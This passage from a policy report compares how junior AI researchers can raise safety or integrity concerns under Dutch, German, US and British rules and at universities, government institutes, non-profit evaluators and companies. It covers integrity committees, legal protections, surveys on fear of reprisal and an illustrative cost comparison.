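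The board then gives an initial judgement. Either side can ask the LOWI, the national board on research integrity, for a second opinion, according to Maastricht University's *Jaarverslag 2024 Commissie Wetenschappelijke Integriteit* (2026). Universities and other research institutions fund the LOWI through membership fees, though it is formally independent of them, according to ENRIO's *Country Report Netherlands*. The LOWI publishes anonymised opinions, but they don't bind a university, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The university's board therefore makes the final decision, unless someone goes to court. Under the draft code, it would have to disclose that it had rejected the LOWI's advice.

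The system can work quickly when senior people support a complaint, but a student who complains about her supervisor has no comparable support. At Wageningen University in 2018, a colleague noticed that data in a doctoral thesis differed from their source and told one of the thesis supervisors. Within a week, the colleague and two supervisors filed a complaint against the doctoral researcher. The integrity committee heard the two sides separately and gave its advice on 17 May, about 11 weeks after the complaint (LOWI, 2019).

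Seniority may also have helped a complainant at Hogeschool Utrecht, a university of applied sciences, who found references to publications that didn't exist. The complainant discussed them with fellow research professors, asked the person responsible a second time and got an admission, then told a director, consulted a confidential adviser and reported the matter to the integrity committee, according to Vereniging Hogescholen's *Klacht WI Hogeschool Utrecht 2025* (2025). A doctoral student might not have dared to question a supervisor a second time.

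Complicated cases can take much longer than ten weeks. In March 2023 Maastricht University's board asked its committee to look into objections to a former doctoral researcher's work, and the committee was still dealing with the request in 2025, according to the university's *Jaarverslag 2025 Commissie Wetenschappelijke Integriteit* (2026). That is at least 21 months, or nearly half of a four-year doctoral contract.

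If the student's supervisor stopped reading her chapters in the meantime, she would have to use a different procedure, because the committee doesn't make recommendations about employment. Dutch whistleblower law, which implements the EU Directive, might protect her, but it can't make her supervisor take an interest in her thesis.

Her other complaint, that the test was too weak, would probably fail at the start. Maastricht's committee can advise the board to reject a complaint about "a purely academic/professional difference of opinion". If she thought the weak test put the public in danger, she might instead report it as suspected malpractice, since under Dutch law a danger to people's safety can count as malpractice even when nobody has falsified anything. The Committee for Reporting Suspected Malpractice at Dutch Universities (2026) lets a confidential adviser assist people who use its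 procedure.

### German ombudspersons and American misconduct rules

German universities must appoint at least one research ombudsperson if they want money from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder. The ombudsperson gives confidential advice, mediates where possible, and can pass a suspicion of misconduct to an investigating committee. A researcher who doesn't trust the local ombudsperson can go to a national ombuds committee that the DFG set up in 1999.

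Under the DFG's code, a report made in good faith should not delay an early-career researcher's qualification or harm her thesis or her chance of a contract extension. A professor can still quietly delay her by taking three months instead of three weeks to comment on a chapter.

Many German universities also have an ethics committee for security-relevant research, which advises on projects whose results someone could use to cause serious harm. A doctoral student who fears that her group's model could help people break into networks can raise this with the committee without accusing anyone of misconduct. The committee's role is mainly advisory, so the project might go ahead even if the committee shares her concern.

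In the United States, the Public Health Service requires universities it funds to take all reasonable and practical steps to protect people who allege research misconduct in good faith. Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion, so copying a paragraph without checking it might not qualify. These rules do not cover many AI researchers, because their funding comes from companies or from the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, which have their own misconduct rules.

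Formal protection hasn't always helped. In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute surveyed 68 people who had reported misconduct in federally funded health research, and 69% said they had suffered at least one bad consequence. That is slightly above the rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's cases. The survey is old and relied on self-reports, but it covered people in official misconduct cases, so it depended less on what journalists chose to report.

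### How many early-career academics are afraid

Surveys of academics cover bullying more often than unsafe research, so they are a better measure of fear than of willingness to report a dangerous model. In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of more than 6,000 doctoral students worldwide, 21% said they had been bullied, and 57% of those students felt unable to discuss it without fear of personal repercussions. This group made up about 12% of all respondents.

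The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, surveyed about 4,000 researchers at all career stages for a report published in 2020, and 37% felt comfortable speaking up about bullying or harassment. The survey relied on volunteers, and people who had been treated badly may have been more likely to answer.

Serge Horbach and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,126 researchers at eight European universities about research misconduct. From what witnesses wrote, they concluded that seniority and temporary contracts seem to affect both whether people report misconduct and whether the university acts on it.

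The Delft advisers report that doctoral students and postdocs don't dare to challenge the people above them, for fear of repercussions. The advisers' records help to explain this fear. Aghaee and colleagues write that doctoral students depend on their supervisors for guidance, assessment, contacts, chances to publish and sometimes an extension. That dependence can continue after graduation if the supervisor is important in the field. Students from abroad may also need a work visa, and they often have more trouble finding a confidential adviser.

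At Delft, supervisors also decide whether a thesis is good enough, and their informal standards differ. A supervisor who wanted to punish a student could ask for one more publication, and nobody could easily show that this was retaliation. The advisers' records show that fear remains a problem even though Delft has the kind of adviser AI companies mostly lack. How many students are afraid is unknown, because the advisers see only people who come to them.

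A complaint can also hurt someone nearly as junior as the person making it. The advisers describe early-career lecturers reported by their doctoral students for unsafe behaviour, often over ordinary disagreements that they could have resolved. Senior colleagues readily took the student's side, and the lecturers quickly lost projects and funding, sometimes without anyone checking both accounts. When the lecturers defended themselves, managers took it as a sign of distrust.

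### Staff of government AI institutes

Bommasani and colleagues noted in their report for California that whistleblower protection is generally stronger in the public sector than in private firms, although private firms build most of the leading models. They added that this protection can sometimes extend to private staff when the government buys AI. One American law, for example, protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could cover a university postdoc as well as a company researcher, but a student on a fellowship might first have to show that she is an employee.

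The main US government AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. Its employees can go to a manager, the department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates retaliation against civil servants. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 also protects some disclosures to journalists, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release. One such law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and much of what developers tell the institute is probably secret. A junior tester would therefore be much safer taking a concern to the inspector general than to a journalist.

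Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its civil servants can raise a concern with a manager or with a nominated officer, an official outside their line of management who gives confidential advice. If the department's answer doesn't satisfy them, they can take a suspected breach of the Civil Service Code to the independent Civil Service Commission. The code forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts, so a junior tester could use this route if a minister's office asked for a worrying test result to be left out of a briefing. She would have a weaker case if she only thought that the institute should have given the model more attempts at the test.

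Neither institute appears to have published a separate procedure for disputes about its own AI tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a dispute procedure for its technical staff, so a public body can run one.

Secrecy law limits the value of these protections. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant who makes a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations can't defend herself by arguing that it was in the public interest. Employment law doesn't protect a disclosure that breaks the Act. A tester who learns that a model can help someone design a weapon may therefore be able to tell several people, but only inside government.

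Political pressure is also a problem, because the people who receive complaints may depend on the politicians the complaints are about. President Trump removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, well before the end of a five-year term. The government also dismissed thousands of probationary employees that month. People in their first year or two of federal service have fewer rights to appeal against dismissal, so the civil service's strong job security often doesn't extend to them. They can still complain of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, but they may not trust it.

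### Staff of non-profit evaluators

A junior employee of a non-profit evaluator may find a problem at her own employer or at the company whose model she is testing. If the problem is at the company, her manager has no share in its profits and may welcome the discovery. But the evaluator needs the company's permission to test its next model, so a director might prefer a private conversation to a critical report. Funders may also be reluctant to support an evaluator that no developer will work with.

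Fewer rules often apply to outside evaluators and small organisations. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover developers' staff but not outside evaluators' staff, although the state's general whistleblower law covers employees of both. In the EU, a private organisation with fewer than 50 workers usually doesn't have to set up an internal channel. In an organisation that small, an anonymous hotline might do little to hide who raised a concern.

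### Are commercial employers worse?

The usual argument is that companies have a profit motive to silence employees, who also have a financial reason to stay silent if they hold equity. A researcher who raises a concern could forfeit her unvested shares, and if the concern delays a release, the shares she already owns may lose value.

That loss in value would be small for a junior researcher. In the earlier example, she earned $200,000 a year and had $150,000 in vested equity after 18 months. If her report reduced the company's value by 2%, she would lose $3,000, less than a week's pay. An executive with $50 million in shares would lose $1 million. Equity may therefore discourage executives from listening more than it discourages her from reporting. If she expects this, she has another reason to think that reporting is futile.

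Losing her job would cost her far more, because she would forfeit $250,000 in unvested equity, or 65 weeks' pay. If another company replaced four-fifths of that equity, she would lose only 13 weeks' pay. Adding the 40 weeks' pay she already expected to lose from reprisal gives 53 weeks' pay. With the same 0.15 chance of reprisal, the expected cost is about 8 weeks' pay.

If a doctoral student's supervisor dropped her and she had to start again elsewhere, she might lose two years of work, equal to 104 weeks of her own, much lower, pay. Even with only a 0.10 chance of reprisal, her expected loss would be 10.4 weeks of pay, more than the company researcher's. But if no other company replaced the lost equity, the company researcher's expected loss would rise to about 16 weeks. These figures are invented, but they show that the comparison depends heavily on how easily each person could replace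 what she lost. Demand for AI researchers is high, which favours company staff for now. It helps less if the researcher needs a new visa or if her former employer's name comes up in every interview.

The trade secrecy argument is stronger against companies than against universities. A doctoral student can often show her logs to someone at another university, while a company researcher may lose her job for doing that. The company researcher is therefore more likely to remain unsure whether she is right. When university research is published, other academics may also find the mistake without the student's help. The difference shrinks when a company pays for university research. The Delft advisers consider doctoral students on projects with outside partners especially vulnerable, because the partners often don't know the university's rules and have other priorities.

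A company can also act much faster. An executive could stop a release or order a new test the same afternoon, while a Dutch integrity committee has up to 14 weeks to give its advice. By then the paper might have influenced other researchers, or the model might be in use. But the committee's members can't take part in a case in which they have an interest, whereas Anthropic's default recipient may have approved the release that the researcher is concerned about.

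Universities, like companies, are weak at dealing with honest work that may be dangerous. A frontier company at least has some staff whose job is to think about such dangers, whereas a university department may never have discussed them.

The evidence doesn't settle which kind of employer is worse. Surveys and advisers' records show that many doctoral students are afraid, and interviews with company staff show similar fears about their careers. But no published survey seems to have asked junior AI researchers at universities and companies the same question, and answers depend heavily on what is asked. Wellcome found that 37% of researchers were comfortable speaking up about bullying, far below the 71.1% of NHS staff who feel safe raising concerns about clinical practice, but reporting a bully is different from reporting an unsafe treatment. Equity may keep junior staff quiet, easy job changes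 may make them bolder, and stronger legal protection may encourage public employees to speak up. These are reasonable inferences from incentives, but nobody has measured the effects among AI researchers.

Companies can copy what universities do well without waiting for that evidence. Private businesses can subscribe to the Dutch code, according to NWO-I, which runs national research institutes in the Netherlands. A company that did so would have to appoint confidential advisers for research integrity. It would still need another route for a junior researcher who thinks a test was too weak, even though it was described honestly.
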